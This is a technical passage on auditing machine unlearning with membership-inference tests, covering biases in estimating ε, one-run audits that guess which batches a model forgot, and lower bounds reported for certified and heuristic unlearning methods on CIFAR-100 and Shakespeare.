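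Taking the largest ε over all forgotten examples biases the estimate further upward, because the maximum tends to select an example whose split raised its estimate by chance. Other effects, such as a weak attack or the ceiling on finite values, push the estimate down. A plug-in estimate is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on the true ε.

The same problem affects published lower bounds. Nasr and colleagues call a bound "technically not valid" if the auditor chose the threshold on the same observations used to compute the bound, but they note that the practice has become common and follow it themselves.

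### Separate samples, corrections and controls

The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of models and measure its errors on another. Modi and colleagues show how much this can change a result. They trained 1,000 models on handwritten digits with DP-SGD, adding a blank image to the data for half of them, and computed lower bounds on ε in several ways. One column of the table uses Clopper–Pearson limits directly, and the other also assumes that the trade-off curve is Gaussian.

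| Models used only to choose the threshold | Clopper–Pearson | With Gaussian assumption |
|---|---|---|
| None (same models for both steps) | 1.44 | 4.01 |
| 25% | 0.13 | 1.86 |
| 50% | 0.89 | 2.31 |
| 75% | 1.16 | 2.87 |

The same experiment gives values from 0.13 to 4.01, depending on the analysis. The lowest values come from choosing the threshold on only a quarter of the models, probably because that left too few scores to find the best threshold reliably. Across the paper's experiments, using separate models to choose the threshold and to compute the bound often lowered the Clopper–Pearson bounds by a factor of three to ten.

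The Gaussian assumption greatly reduces the amount of data an audit needs. When Nasr and colleagues audited DP-SGD in a worst-case setting, they needed 1,000 observations for a tight bound with this assumption and 100 million without it. But Modi's group proves that the assumption can fail even for DP-SGD, for example when each training step uses a random selection of the data or when the attacker sees only the final model.

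An auditor who wants to use all the models for both steps can correct for the number of tests. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted chance of error by that number. For 500 photographs and an overall confidence of 95%, each photograph's bound may fail only 0.01% of the time. With 512 models of each kind, a perfect attack on one photograph then supports a bound of 3.9 instead of 4.9. For the attack with five false positives and an FNR of one half, the bound falls from 3.0 to about 2.35.

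These values are corrected only for the number of photographs. If the auditor also tried 100 thresholds on each photograph, the correction would have to cover 50,000 tests. That correction would be overly strict because neighbouring thresholds give almost the same results but count as separate tests. Modi and colleagues found that the corrected bounds were often negligible.

A control experiment can measure the bias. The auditor retrains two groups of models with different seeds, treats one group as unlearned, and runs the full evaluation with the same number of models and the same threshold search. The true ε is zero, so any positive estimate comes from the evaluation. If the estimated ε averages 1.5 across photographs for an unlearning method and 1.2 for the control, most of the apparent failure may be noise. The auditor can't correct for this by subtracting the control's average from the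 method's, because the search inflates ε by a different amount when the distributions differ.

Triantafillou and colleagues used retrained models as a reference point when they tested a group attack, but they did not report the same control for ε. That control would show the forgetting quality a perfect method could reach in their evaluation, and how far the leading entries were from it.

### Attacks with no errors of one kind

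The competition avoided infinite values of ε by discarding any rule that made errors on only one kind of model. Clopper–Pearson limits are a less drastic solution because they turn a zero count into a small positive rate.

Discarding a rule can throw away the stronger evidence, as it did for the invented photograph in the account of the competition's scoring. The rule with the largest finite ε misjudged 20 unlearned models and 352 retrained ones, for a plug-in estimate of 2.08. Its 95% bound, ignoring the search over rules, is about 1.5. The discarded rule misjudged no unlearned models and 470 retrained ones, and its bound, computed the same way, is about 2.1.

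Trying more thresholds would hide this problem but make the result depend on a single error. If the auditor moved the discarded rule's threshold just far enough to misjudge one unlearned model, the rule would still identify at least 42 retrained models. Its plug-in estimate would then be at least log 42 ≈ 3.7, so the rule would go from being discarded to having by far the largest ε.

### The competition team's own checks

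After the competition, Triantafillou and colleagues tested how much these problems affected their results. To check the threshold search, they chose each photograph's rule on 1,024 models of each kind and measured its errors on a fresh 1,024. Some rules never made one type of error on the fresh models, which would again have prevented the calculation, so they smoothed the fresh scores with kernel density estimation, which replaces each score with a small bump and adds the bumps.

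Forgetting quality rose for the tested methods, as expected if the original procedure had overestimated ε. The team judged the effect mild, and the ranking of the methods did not change. Smoothing may explain part of the rise, because it spreads the scores into ranges where no model had scored and so raises the smallest error rates. The check supports the ranking more strongly than any particular value of ε.

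The team also varied the number of fresh models used to measure errors, but still used 1,024 models to choose the rules. More fresh models gave slightly lower forgetting quality, but the differences were well within the confidence intervals and the ranking stayed the same. This experiment doesn't show what would happen if the auditor also had fewer models for choosing the rules.

The team also ran checks on the reuse of models. They wanted 20 separate estimates of forgetting quality for each method, to see how much the result varied. They compared four ways of getting these estimates, each using 1,024 unlearned and 1,024 retrained models per estimate.

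- *Full* trains new original and retrained models for every estimate. The 20 results are independent, which makes this the statistically correct version.
- *Reuse-N-N* trains 1,024 original and 1,024 retrained models once. Each estimate uses them again but repeats the unlearning with new seeds.
- *Reuse-N-1* also keeps the same retrained models, but starts every unlearning run from a single original model. The competition used this version with 512 models and only one estimate.
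- *Bootstrapping* trains a pool of 8,192 models of each kind and draws 1,024 from it for each estimate. The same model can appear more than once.

Full, Reuse-N-N and bootstrapping gave similar values and the same ranking. Reuse-N-1 underestimated the forgetting quality of Fanchuan, which won the competition even though the setup put it at this disadvantage. Fanchuan adds no random noise of its own, so the team suspects that its runs from one original model cover too little of the range of retrained models.

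Bootstrapping from a larger pool brought the results closer to those of Full. Drawing more samples from the same pool did not, as one would expect, since repeated draws add no new information about how training varies. The 20 estimates in Reuse-N-N also share the same trained models, so their spread leaves out some of the variation that would come from new training runs. In every setup, the spread measures only how much the estimate fluctuates. If the search for thresholds inflates all 20 estimates, their confidence interval can be narrow and still miss the true value.

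### The cost in trained models

The table gives the number of models each setup needs. Every unlearning method can use the same original and retrained models, but each method needs its own unlearning runs.

| Setup | Original models | Retrained models | Unlearning runs per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 20,480 | 20,480 | 20,480 |
| Bootstrapping | 8,192 | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Reuse-N-N | 1,024 | 1,024 | 20,480 |
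| Reuse-N-1 | 1 | 1,024 | 20,480 |
| Competition | 1 | 512 | 512 |

These numbers are manageable for a small image classifier but not for a large language model. Even with modest models, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues used about 10,000 hours of GPU time to train 6,666 models, partly to find out whether an auditor can safely test several examples on each model.

Triantafillou's team objects that unlearning is meant to avoid retraining, so an evaluation that takes more computation than retraining defeats the purpose. A company with one deletion request could meet it by retraining one model without the data, whereas estimating ε as the competition did would require 512 such models.

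The team answers that a company could evaluate a method once and then use it for many requests. As a rough calculation, suppose an unlearning run takes a fifth of the time needed for retraining, the most the competition allowed. Evaluating one method as the competition did would then take about as much computation as 615 retrainings. Each later deletion saves four-fifths of a retraining, so the savings would match the computation spent on the evaluation after about 770 requests. With the Full setup, this would take more than 56,000 requests.

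This answer works only if the evaluation also holds for later requests. Triantafillou and colleagues say that assuming so would require strong evidence that a method's performance does not change unexpectedly with a new forget set or dataset. Some of the leading methods lost their advantage in their own experiment with handwritten characters, which gives reason for doubt. Their definition also applies to one dataset and one forget set at a time, so even a precise estimate of ε for one group of users does not bound ε for the next.

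## Can many forgotten examples be tested in the same run?

The NeurIPS competition used 1,024 models to estimate each photograph's ε, because each model supplied only one score for that photograph. An auditor could use fewer models by pooling guesses about many examples. But guesses about the same model all depend on one training run, and the usual confidence intervals require independent observations. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) solved this problem for differential privacy. Sarmasarkar and colleagues built a related audit for unlearning in 2026.

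### One training run, many guesses

Steinke and colleagues start with m examples, called *canaries*, and toss a fair coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. They train one model and give every canary a score, such as how much its loss fell during training. They guess that the highest-scoring canaries were in the data and that the lowest-scoring ones were not, and they can abstain on those in between.

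Before training, the odds on each coin are even. If the training algorithm is differentially private with δ = 0, seeing the model can multiply those odds by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, even for someone who knows how all the other coins landed. Each guess is therefore right with probability at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, whatever happened with the other guesses. If the auditor makes r guesses and gets v right, the 95% lower bound is the largest ε for which

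$$\Pr\left[\mathrm{Binomial}\left(r,\tfrac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}\right)\ge v\right]\le 0.05 .$$

With 90 correct guesses out of 100, the bound is 1.63.

Only the coin flips, not the scores, have to be independent. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) points out that scores from a single model are correlated and that the bound holds whatever the correlation. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025), auditors were already planting several canaries at once as a heuristic before Steinke's team formally justified the practice.

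The team tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 canaries and an attacker who could see every step of training. For proven ε values of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the lower bounds were 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. At ε = 8, planting the canaries reduced the model's accuracy from 78% to 76%. The team tried several numbers of guesses and reported the best result, which they acknowledge lowers the true confidence level.

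### What a single run can miss

The bound can come close to the true ε when every guess is equally informative. In an idealised case with ε = 4, 10,000 guesses support a bound of 3.87. Gaussian noise is harder to audit. Steinke and colleagues considered 100,000 canaries whose scores follow two bell curves one standard deviation apart, for which ε is 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Their best bound was 2.675, from 1,439 correct guesses out of 1,510. More guesses would have weakened the bound because the added ones were less certain, and fewer would have weakened it because chance could more easily explain the result. The proof must also cover algorithms that rarely fail but expose many canaries at once when they do, which multiplies the effect of δ by roughly 100 to 1,000.

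Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, trace the gap to three causes. They illustrate each with an algorithm that has an infinite ε but on which a one-run auditor can do little better than guess at random:

- An algorithm publishes one randomly chosen record. The auditor learns nothing about the other records and has to guess about many of them. Abstaining helps when enough records are exposed, but here only one is.
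- An algorithm usually publishes nothing and occasionally publishes everything. A single run will probably miss the bad case.
- An algorithm publishes only whether the number of ones in its data is odd or even. Someone who knew all the other entries could work out the last one, but the auditor doesn't know them. Keinan and colleagues call this *interference*.

Telling the guesser the right answer after each guess reduces interference between canaries. In a simplified version of DP-SGD, the ordinary bound fell when more than five canaries shared a parameter, while the bound with this feedback kept rising.

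Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Auditing f-differential privacy in one run*, get tighter estimates by testing a whole trade-off curve instead of a single pair (ε, δ). According to *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025), their auditor sorts the canaries into sets, trains on one canary from each set and guesses which one was used. The results are then evidence for or against a proposed curve. Such a curve is easier to propose for DP-SGD, which adds a known amount of noise, than for a heuristic unlearning method.

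### Guessing which batches the model forgot

Sarmasarkar and colleagues apply the guessing game to unlearning. One run of their audit has five steps.

1. The auditor divides the forget set into m batches and chooses half of them at random. If m is odd, one half has an extra batch.
2. The auditor trains a model on the retain set and the chosen batches.
3. The auditor applies the unlearning method to remove the chosen batches.
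4. An attack examines the unlearned model. It labels r/2 batches "chosen" and r/2 "not chosen", and abstains on the rest.
5. The auditor counts the correct labels. This count, between 0 and r, is the *overlap score* V.

The auditor repeats these steps L times with a new random choice each time, then takes the mean or median score.

The attacker knows the retain set, all the candidate batches, and the training and unlearning algorithms. In the tests on neural networks, the attacker sees only the unlearned model's outputs on the candidate examples, and never the original model. Choosing exactly half of the batches keeps the number of forgotten batches the same in every run, so the attacker learns nothing from that number. But it makes the choices dependent, since learning that one batch was chosen makes the others slightly less likely to have been chosen. Steinke's binomial calculation no longer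 applies directly, so Sarmasarkar's team proved a new bound.

The audit needs no retrained models, because it is a version of the held-out comparison. Retraining would use the same retain set whichever batches the auditor had chosen, so an attacker who can tell which batches the model forgot has shown that unlearning fell short of retraining. Like the held-out comparison, the audit cannot detect when a method damages every model in the same way.

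### From correct guesses to ε

Suppose a method satisfies the definition with δ = 0 for every choice of batches. As in the held-out comparison, the unlearned models from any two choices are each within ε of the retrained models, so they are within 2ε of each other by a form of the triangle inequality. The method therefore has a budget of 2ε under *local differential privacy*, a version of differential privacy that compares any two inputs, here any two choices of batches. By post-processing, the same limit applies to the attack's guesses.

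The next step is to limit how well the guesses can identify the true choice. There are $M=\binom{m}{\lfloor m/2\rfloor}$ possible choices, and each starts with probability 1/M. A particular set of guesses t can be at most $e^{2\varepsilon}$ times as likely under one choice s as under any of the other M − 1. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\Pr[\text{choice}=s\mid\text{guesses}=t]\;\le\;\frac{e^{2\varepsilon}}{e^{2\varepsilon}+M-1}.$$

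With six batches, M is 20. If ε = 0.5, the guesses can raise the probability of any one choice from 5% to at most 12.5%.

Several choices can produce the same overlap score, so the proof counts them. The number of choices that agree with exactly u of the r guesses is

$$N_u=\sum_{a+b=u}\binom{r/2}{a}\binom{r/2}{b}\binom{m-r}{\lceil (m-r)/2\rceil-(a-b)} .$$

Here a and b are the numbers of correct "chosen" and "not chosen" labels. The third factor counts the ways to fill in the batches on which the attack abstained so that half of all the batches are chosen. With six batches and no abstentions, one choice matches all six guesses, nine match four, nine match two and one matches none. Multiplying each count by the limit for a single choice gives

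$$\Pr[V=u]\;\le\;\pi_u=N_u\,\frac{e^{2\varepsilon}}{e^{2\varepsilon}+M-1}.$$

At ε = 0.5, the probability of a perfect score of six is at most 12.5%. For a score of four, the formula gives an upper bound of 113%, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 100%. Imperfect scores can therefore be much weaker evidence than perfect ones in this audit.

The last step combines the L runs, which are independent. For the mean score, Sarmasarkar and colleagues prove that

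$$\Pr[\text{mean}\ge v]\;\le\;\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\left(e^{-\lambda v}\sum_{u=0}^{r}e^{\lambda u}\pi_u\right)^{L},$$

where the auditor may use whichever λ makes the right side smallest. For the median to reach v, at least half of the runs must reach v, which gives

$$\Pr[\text{median}\ge v]\;\le\;\binom{L}{\lceil L/2\rceil}\left(\sum_{u\ge v}\pi_u\right)^{\lceil L/2\rceil}.$$

The auditor finds the largest 2ε at which the limit is at most 5%, then halves it to get a lower bound on the ε of unlearning. The team used the mean for its main results, and the median usually gave similar values.

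A rejection shows that the method breaks the claimed guarantee for at least one of the possible choices, but not which one.

### Two batches and 100 runs

In the smallest case, the auditor divides the forget set into batches A and B. In each run, the auditor trains a model on one batch, unlearns it, and uses the attack to guess which batch it was. With two choices, a guess is right with probability at most $p=e^{2\varepsilon}/(1+e^{2\varepsilon})$.

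Suppose the attack is right in all 100 runs. The limit for the mean becomes $p^{100}$. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 0.9705, and

$$2\varepsilon=\log\frac{0.9705}{0.0295}\approx3.49,\qquad \varepsilon\approx1.75 .$$

The auditor can reject any claim of pure ε-unlearning with ε below 1.75, using 100 unlearned models for the test (and more to prepare the attack).

If the attack is right in only 90 runs, the mean formula gives a bound of 0.43. Steinke's binomial calculation is also valid here, because each run involves a single guess between two options, and it gives 1.63, or 0.82 after halving. The mean formula's bound is lower because it limits the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer separately, at p each, although they must sum to 1. The median formula cannot produce a bound with two batches, because even at ε = 0 its limit on the probability of 100 perfect runs is far above 1.

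### More batches, higher ceilings

With more batches, the attack must pick the true choice from many more possibilities, so a perfect score is stronger evidence. The table shows the mean formula's bounds, already halved, for an attack that labels every batch correctly in every run.

| Batches | Possible choices | Highest bound, 10 runs | Highest bound, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.53 | 1.75 |
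| 6 | 20 | 2.00 | 3.22 |
| 100 | 10²⁹ | 33.9 | 35.1 |

Sarmasarkar and colleagues give ceilings of 4.00 for six batches and about 68 for 100 batches with ten runs. Those values match the formula before halving. Adding batches raises the ceiling far more than adding runs does.

The large bounds are possible because this ε covers the whole forget set. Steinke's ε limits what a model reveals about one canary, but the definition of unlearning compares a model that forgot the entire set with one that never saw any of it. Weak evidence about thousands of images can add up to a large bound, even if no single image is easy to recognise. Suppose there are 4,500 batches of one image each, and an attack makes 3,000 guesses per run and gets 60% right on average over ten runs. For a single canary, 60% accuracy corresponds to an ε of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In the unlearning audit, the same accuracy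 gives a lower bound of about 30, because fewer than one in 10²⁷ of the possible choices would match the guesses that well by chance.

The ceiling matters only if the attack can get near it. Certified methods add noise that hides most of the evidence about a single image, so an attack with thousands of tiny batches would do no better than chance. Larger batches pool the evidence, so the team divided its CIFAR-100 forget set of 4,500 images into six batches of 750 for certified methods and 4,500 single-image batches for heuristic ones. With six batches and 100 runs, even a perfect attack gives a bound of only 3.22, so that design could not contradict a certificate with a larger ε, however badly the method had failed.

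### How many guesses to make

An attack can abstain on the batches where its guesses are least certain, but a perfect score on the rest then gives a weaker bound. With 100 batches and ten runs, 100 correct guesses per run give a bound of about 34, while 60 correct guesses and 40 abstentions per run give about 20. In the second case, about 1.4 × 10¹¹ choices of batches fit the guesses equally well.

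The best number of guesses is usually in the middle of the range. When the team audited a method that trains in reverse on the forget set, using single-image batches, the bound rose from 17 with 100 guesses to 90 with 2,000. It then fell to 67 with 4,000, because the attack had to label images for which there was little evidence. The team used 3,000 guesses for its main comparison of heuristic methods on CIFAR-100. As with thresholds, an auditor has to fix this number before seeing the scores.

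### The two attacks

For small batches, the team uses a *batchwise* attack modelled on LiRA. The auditor trains and unlearns 50 models with random choices of batches. The attack uses their scores to fit two bell curves for each image in the forget set, as U-LiRA does. For a new model, it adds up the evidence from all the images in each batch. It then labels the r/2 batches with the strongest evidence "chosen" and the r/2 with the weakest "not chosen". The test itself needs ten more runs, so auditing one heuristic method takes 60 runs of training and unlearning.

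The *joint* attack treats each possible choice of batches as a separate hypothesis. For every choice, the auditor trains and unlearns 50 models and fits a bell curve to each image's scores. The attack then selects the choice that best fits the new model's scores on all the images together, and never abstains. It can use patterns that involve several batches, which helps with the interference that Keinan and colleagues describe. However, the number of hypotheses grows quickly with the number of batches. Six batches have 20 possible choices and need 1,000 preparatory runs, while 100 batches would have about 10²⁹ choices.

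The team tried the batchwise attack on a noisy method without a certificate. After the first unlearning step, the attack gave bounds of only 0.11 with six batches and 0.007 with smaller batches, so the team used the joint attack for certified methods.

Both attacks assume that scores follow bell curves, but the bound is valid even if they don't. If the assumption is wrong, the attack makes more mistakes and the bound is lower. However, the auditor has to prepare the attack on one set of runs and test it on another.

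### The restriction to δ = 0

Sarmasarkar and colleagues report their bounds on neural networks at δ = 0. A rejection at δ = 0 does not refute a certificate that allows a positive δ, and certificates for methods with Gaussian noise always allow one.

The team also proves a version for δ above zero, but it is useless with thousands of batches. Passing through the retrained model turns δ into $\delta'=(1+e^{\varepsilon})\delta$. The proof then adds this slack separately for every set of guesses the attack could make. If K is the number of such sets, the limit on each score becomes

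$$\pi_u=N_u\,\frac{e^{2\varepsilon}+\frac{M-1}{M}K\delta'}{e^{2\varepsilon}+M-1}.$$

With 4,500 batches and 3,000 guesses, K is about 10²¹⁴³ and M is about 10¹³⁵³. Even if δ′ is 10⁻¹⁰, the limit is far above 1 for every possible score, so the test can never reject anything. The test is valid only when δ′ is below M/K, which here is about 10⁻⁷⁹⁰.

With few batches, the extra term is small. Six batches with no abstentions have K = M = 20. For a certificate of ε = 2 at δ = 10⁻⁵, the term would then add less than 0.002 to $e^{2\varepsilon}$, which is about 55. The bound of 1.75 in the two-batch example would barely change. The problem is therefore most serious in audits of heuristic methods, which use thousands of batches, but most of these methods have no certificate to refute.

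A different argument, which the team does not use, avoids the factor K. Apply the definition once to all the sets of guesses that would score at least v, instead of to each set separately. Averaging over the possible choices gives

$$\Pr[V\ge v]\;\le\;e^{2\varepsilon}\,\frac{\sum_{u\ge v}N_u}{M}+(1+e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta .$$

With 4,500 batches and 3,000 guesses, about 1,630 correct guesses in a single run would then be enough to reject ε = 5 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The last term still grows with ε. At δ = 10⁻⁵, it passes 5% when ε is about 8.5, so one run could never reject a larger ε at the 5% level.

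## What have audits found about certified and heuristic methods?

In July 2026, Sarmasarkar and colleagues published lower bounds on ε for six unlearning methods. On an image classifier, bounds for the heuristic methods reached 100, while those for two certified methods stayed near zero. The difference comes partly from the methods and partly from how the team audited them.

The image classifier was a small network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The retain set had 40,500 images, and each run also trained on a random half of 4,500 candidates for forgetting. The team drew these candidates at random for the *random split*, and from classes almost entirely absent from the retain set for the *label-separated split*. The other model predicted the text of Shakespeare's plays one text character at a time. Its candidates were the lines of 33 of 300 speaking roles, cut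 into 400 passages.

### The six methods

- *Retain-set fine-tuning* continues ordinary training on the retain set alone, for 50 passes through the images or 8 through the text.
- *Ascent on the forget set* trains in reverse on the forget set for two passes and then fine-tunes on the retain set.
- *Interleaved descent–ascent* combines the two. At regular intervals, a training step on the retain set also raises the error on the forget set. After a few passes, the method drops these reverse steps and only fine-tunes.
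- The *Newton update* comes from Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*. It uses the slope and curvature of the loss to estimate where retraining would have put the parameters, moves there in one step and adds Gaussian noise.
- *Model clipping* comes from Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*. Each step trains on the retain set, pulls the parameters into a small ball around zero and adds noise. After enough noisy steps to reach the target ε, the method fine-tunes without noise.
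- *Rewind-to-Delete*, by Mu and Klabjan, returns to a checkpoint saved during the original training. It continues from there on the retain set and adds noise at the end. Going further back requires more computation but less noise.

### What the heuristic methods left behind

The table gives 95% lower bounds at δ = 0. It includes the Newton update because the team ran it without a valid certificate. The interleaved method took a reverse step at every other training step.

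| Method | CIFAR-100, random | CIFAR-100, label-separated | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retain-set fine-tuning | 81.5 | 84 | 16.1 |
| Ascent on the forget set | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Interleaved descent–ascent | 101 | 0 | 13.2 |
| Newton update | 142.5 | 10 | 4.2 |

On CIFAR-100, ascent did about as badly as fine-tuning alone. Its reverse phase used a learning rate of 0.001, while the later fine-tuning went up to 0.1, so the reverse steps may have changed little. On Shakespeare, the reverse phase used a rate of 0.05, half that of the fine-tuning, and the bound was only 0.17. Strengthening the reverse steps also helped the interleaved method. Tripling their weight and continuing them for seven passes instead of four lowered its Shakespeare bound from 13.2 to 0.17.

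The audit cannot detect damage common to all the unlearned models, so a bound of 0.17 does not prove that ascent worked well on Shakespeare. The text model also had less to forget than the image classifiers. It predicted about 56% of characters correctly in its training text and 53% in new text. The image classifiers were right on about 92% of the retain set but only 54% of test images, which suggests that they had memorised many training images. The number of guesses also limits how high the bound can be. With 100 guesses on a set of 400 passages, even a perfect attack on the text model could not have produced a bound above about 34. With 3,000 guesses on a set of 4,500 images, the maximum was about 1,040.

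In the label-separated split, models unlearned by ascent classified fewer than 3% of the forgotten images correctly. A retrained model would also get nearly all of them wrong, because it would have seen almost no images from those classes. An auditor comparing accuracies would find little wrong, but the attack, which used the models' probabilities, gave a bound of 86.

The interleaved method's bound fell from 101 to 0 when Sarmasarkar's team separated the labels, but it rose to 66 when only every fifth step was a reverse step. The team suggests that forgetting is harder in a random split because the retained images share features with the forgotten ones. This explanation does not cover every method, since the bounds for fine-tuning and ascent rose slightly after label separation.

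Other evaluations also found that fine-tuning leaves much of the forgotten data's influence in the model. It had the lowest forgetting quality in the tests after the NeurIPS competition. *Variance-Reduced (ε,δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients* (2026) also found it vulnerable to membership inference, and notes that nothing in fine-tuning raises the model's loss on the forgotten examples. The paper reports the attack's accuracy but not ε.

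### Why a bound of 80 can be less alarming than an ε of 6

The competition's largest finite ε for one photograph was about 6. A CIFAR-100 bound of 80 pools weak evidence about thousands of images, so it is not necessarily far worse. With 3,000 guesses per run, an attack has to be right about 66% of the time to reach 80 and about 71% of the time to reach the Newton update's 142.5.

For a single image, 66% accuracy corresponds to an ε of only about 0.66. An ε of 6 for one photograph means an attack could recognise many models of one kind while almost never mistaking a model of the other kind for one of them. The person in that photograph is more exposed than a typical person in a forget set with an ε bound of 80.

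The bound also depends heavily on how the auditor groups the images. Sarmasarkar's team audited ascent on the same 4,500 candidates with four batch sizes. For each batch size, the table shows the largest bound across the numbers of guesses the team tried.

| Images per batch | Number of batches | Largest bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,500 | 90.1 |
| 10 | 450 | 65.2 |
| 100 | 45 | 13.3 |
| 500 | 9 | 1.3 |

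Every row uses the same unlearning method. With nine batches, perfect guessing in ten runs would give a bound of only about 2.9, so the small value in the last row reflects a weaker test rather than better unlearning.

The team tested the certified methods with a six-batch design that could not give a bound above 3.22, so the gap between 80 and zero exaggerates the difference in unlearning. Some difference probably remains, because ascent still had a bound of 1.3 with nine batches, even though the team used a simpler attack and fewer runs than for the certified methods.

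### The Newton update outside its conditions

Sarmasarkar and colleagues describe the Newton update as certified only for convex losses and attribute its bound of 142.5 to the network's nonconvex loss. But Zhang and colleagues present their theorem as an extension to nonconvex losses. It has other conditions. Training must keep the parameters within a distance C of zero. The method must also add a number λ to every direction of curvature, and λ must exceed the norm of the curvature matrix. The distance between the estimate $\tilde w$ and the retrained parameters $\tilde w^*$ then satisfies

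$$\|\tilde w-\tilde w^*\|\;\le\;\frac{2C(MC+\lambda)}{\lambda+\lambda_{\min}},$$

where M limits how quickly the curvature changes and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest curvature in any direction. The noise must be large enough to mask this distance.

As λ grows, the limit approaches 2C, the greatest possible distance between any two models in the ball, and the correction shrinks towards zero. With a very large λ, the method therefore leaves the model almost unchanged and relies on noise to hide the difference. When Zhang's team raised λ from 10 to 10,000 on a CIFAR-10 classifier, the proven limit fell from 390 to 44, but the actual distance stayed at about 26.

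The audit used λ = 0.0005, although its other settings allowed for curvature of up to 1,000, so λ was almost certainly too small for the theorem. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.001, and using it to mask a distance of 44 gives a μ of 44,000 and an ε of almost a billion. That distance comes from a different network, but the calculation shows why a bound of 142.5 does not refute the theorem. Even in the original paper, the certificate's value is imprecise, because Zhang's team could not compute the smoothness constants and chose them as settings.

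The audit shows that the update removed little. The unlearned models correctly classified 67% of the images they were meant to forget, close to the 69% on the retain set and well above the 51% on test images. In Zhang's own CIFAR-10 experiment, the update lowered accuracy on the forget set from 88.0% to 87.8%, while retraining lowered it to 82.7%. Zhang and colleagues still considered the method effective, partly because their membership inference attack was no more accurate on the unlearned model than on a retrained one.

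Adding more noise lowered the audit's bound but damaged the classifier.

| Standard deviation of noise | Lower bound on ε | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 142.5 | 51% |
| 0.005 | 28.5 | 42% |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 19% |

### Why the certified methods scored near zero

The team audited model clipping with certificates of up to ε = 100,000, and every bound was about zero. The audit could have refuted a certificate of ε = 1 but did not, and its bounds could not go high enough to refute certificates of 10 or 100,000. Two of the audit's three authors, Koloskova and Koyejo, also helped design model clipping.

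A rough calculation suggests that the true ε is far below 100,000. In that setting, each step shrank the parameter vector to a length of at most 0.225 and then added noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each parameter. The network's layers contain about 270,000 parameters, so the noise vector has a length of about 0.52, more than twice that of the shrunken parameter vector. The next step shrinks their sum to about 40% of its length. Ignoring the training steps in between, ten rounds would reduce the original model's contribution by a factor of about 10,000, and the method ran 4,041 rounds. It therefore nearly erases the network and then trains a new one on the retain set.

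The proof also covers a much worse case, in which two models are on opposite sides of the ball, 0.45 apart. That distance is 450 times the standard deviation of the noise. Hiding it in a single step gives μ = 450 and an ε of roughly μ²/2, or 101,000, close to the certified value.

The audit also gave a bound of zero after only one noisy step, probably because its attack saw only the network's outputs. The attacker knew the initial weights and the order of the training data, and so could have computed the trained model for each choice of batches. If two such models pointed in directions only five degrees apart, they would be about 0.02 apart after the first pull, or 20 standard deviations of the noise. Someone reading the parameters could then tell them apart almost perfectly, provided that any earlier noise was no larger.

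*Rewind-to-delete* also had small bounds, though somewhat larger than those for model clipping. The team could test it only on a very poor classifier, with an accuracy of about 4%. The proof covers training that uses the whole dataset at every step, and the noise it requires is

$$\sigma=\frac{2mG\,h(K)\sqrt{2\log(1.25/\delta)}}{Ln\varepsilon},\qquad h(K)=\left[\left(1+\tfrac{\eta Ln}{n-m}\right)^{T-K}-1\right](1+\eta L)^K .$$

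Here, m of the n training examples are to be forgotten, G is an upper bound on the slope of the loss, L is an upper bound on how quickly that slope changes, and η is the learning rate. Training takes T steps, and unlearning repeats the last K of them. This form of the theorem applies to ε up to 1, and the audit used a related formula for larger ε.

h(K) describes how far two training runs could drift apart in the worst case. With few deletions and the largest learning rate that the theorem allows, this distance grows by about 50% at each step. Over the audit's 40 steps, it grows by a factor of about 10 million. Real training runs may diverge much less, but the noise has to cover the worst case. A classifier with 4% accuracy has learned little about any image, so a low bound on its ε is little evidence of how the method would perform on a useful model.

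In *Rewind-to-Delete*, Mu and Klabjan tested more accurate networks, but with a fixed amount of noise and without full-dataset steps. They measured membership inference by AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a random forgotten example above a random unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For a network that classified celebrities' faces by gender, they report 0.52 to 0.56 for their own method, 0.50 for retraining, 0.60 for fine-tuning and for the Newton update, and 0.62 for SCRUB. This ranking of the methods agrees with the audit, although AUC does not determine ε. The paper also counts a larger drop in performance on the forgotten faces as better unlearning. Its method caused a larger drop than retraining did, but under the definition of unlearning that would be a detectable difference from retraining.

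### Slack in the proof or weakness in the attack

Sarmasarkar and colleagues tried to separate these explanations on simple convex problems, where the attacker could read the parameters. For each method, they fitted one normal distribution to the parameters of 50 models that had unlearned a forget set, and another to those of 50 models put through the same unlearning algorithm with nothing to remove. They then drew 200,000 samples from these distributions and measured how often an attack attributed a sample to the wrong one. The confidence level accounts for randomness in the samples but not for errors in fitting each distribution to only 50 models.

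One method, perturbed Newton, which the team tested on a loss with a single parameter, took a corrective step and added noise. The other, output perturbation, only clipped the parameters of a linear regression and added noise.

| Certified ε | Bound for perturbed Newton | Bound for output perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.29 | 1.45 |
| 20 | – | 4.43 |
| 100 | 2.33 | 10.20 |
| 400 | 6.24 | – |
| 800 | 10.20 | – |

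The value 10.20 is the ceiling for this number of draws, so the true ε in those rows could be much larger.

For output perturbation, the gap between 4.43 and 20 could arise even if the proof is tight. If two normal distributions are 4.5 standard deviations apart, an attack that picks the likelier one gives a lower bound on ε of about 4.4, while their actual ε at δ = 0.01 is about 20. The actual ε is larger because it depends on rare outcomes that barely affect the attack's error rates.

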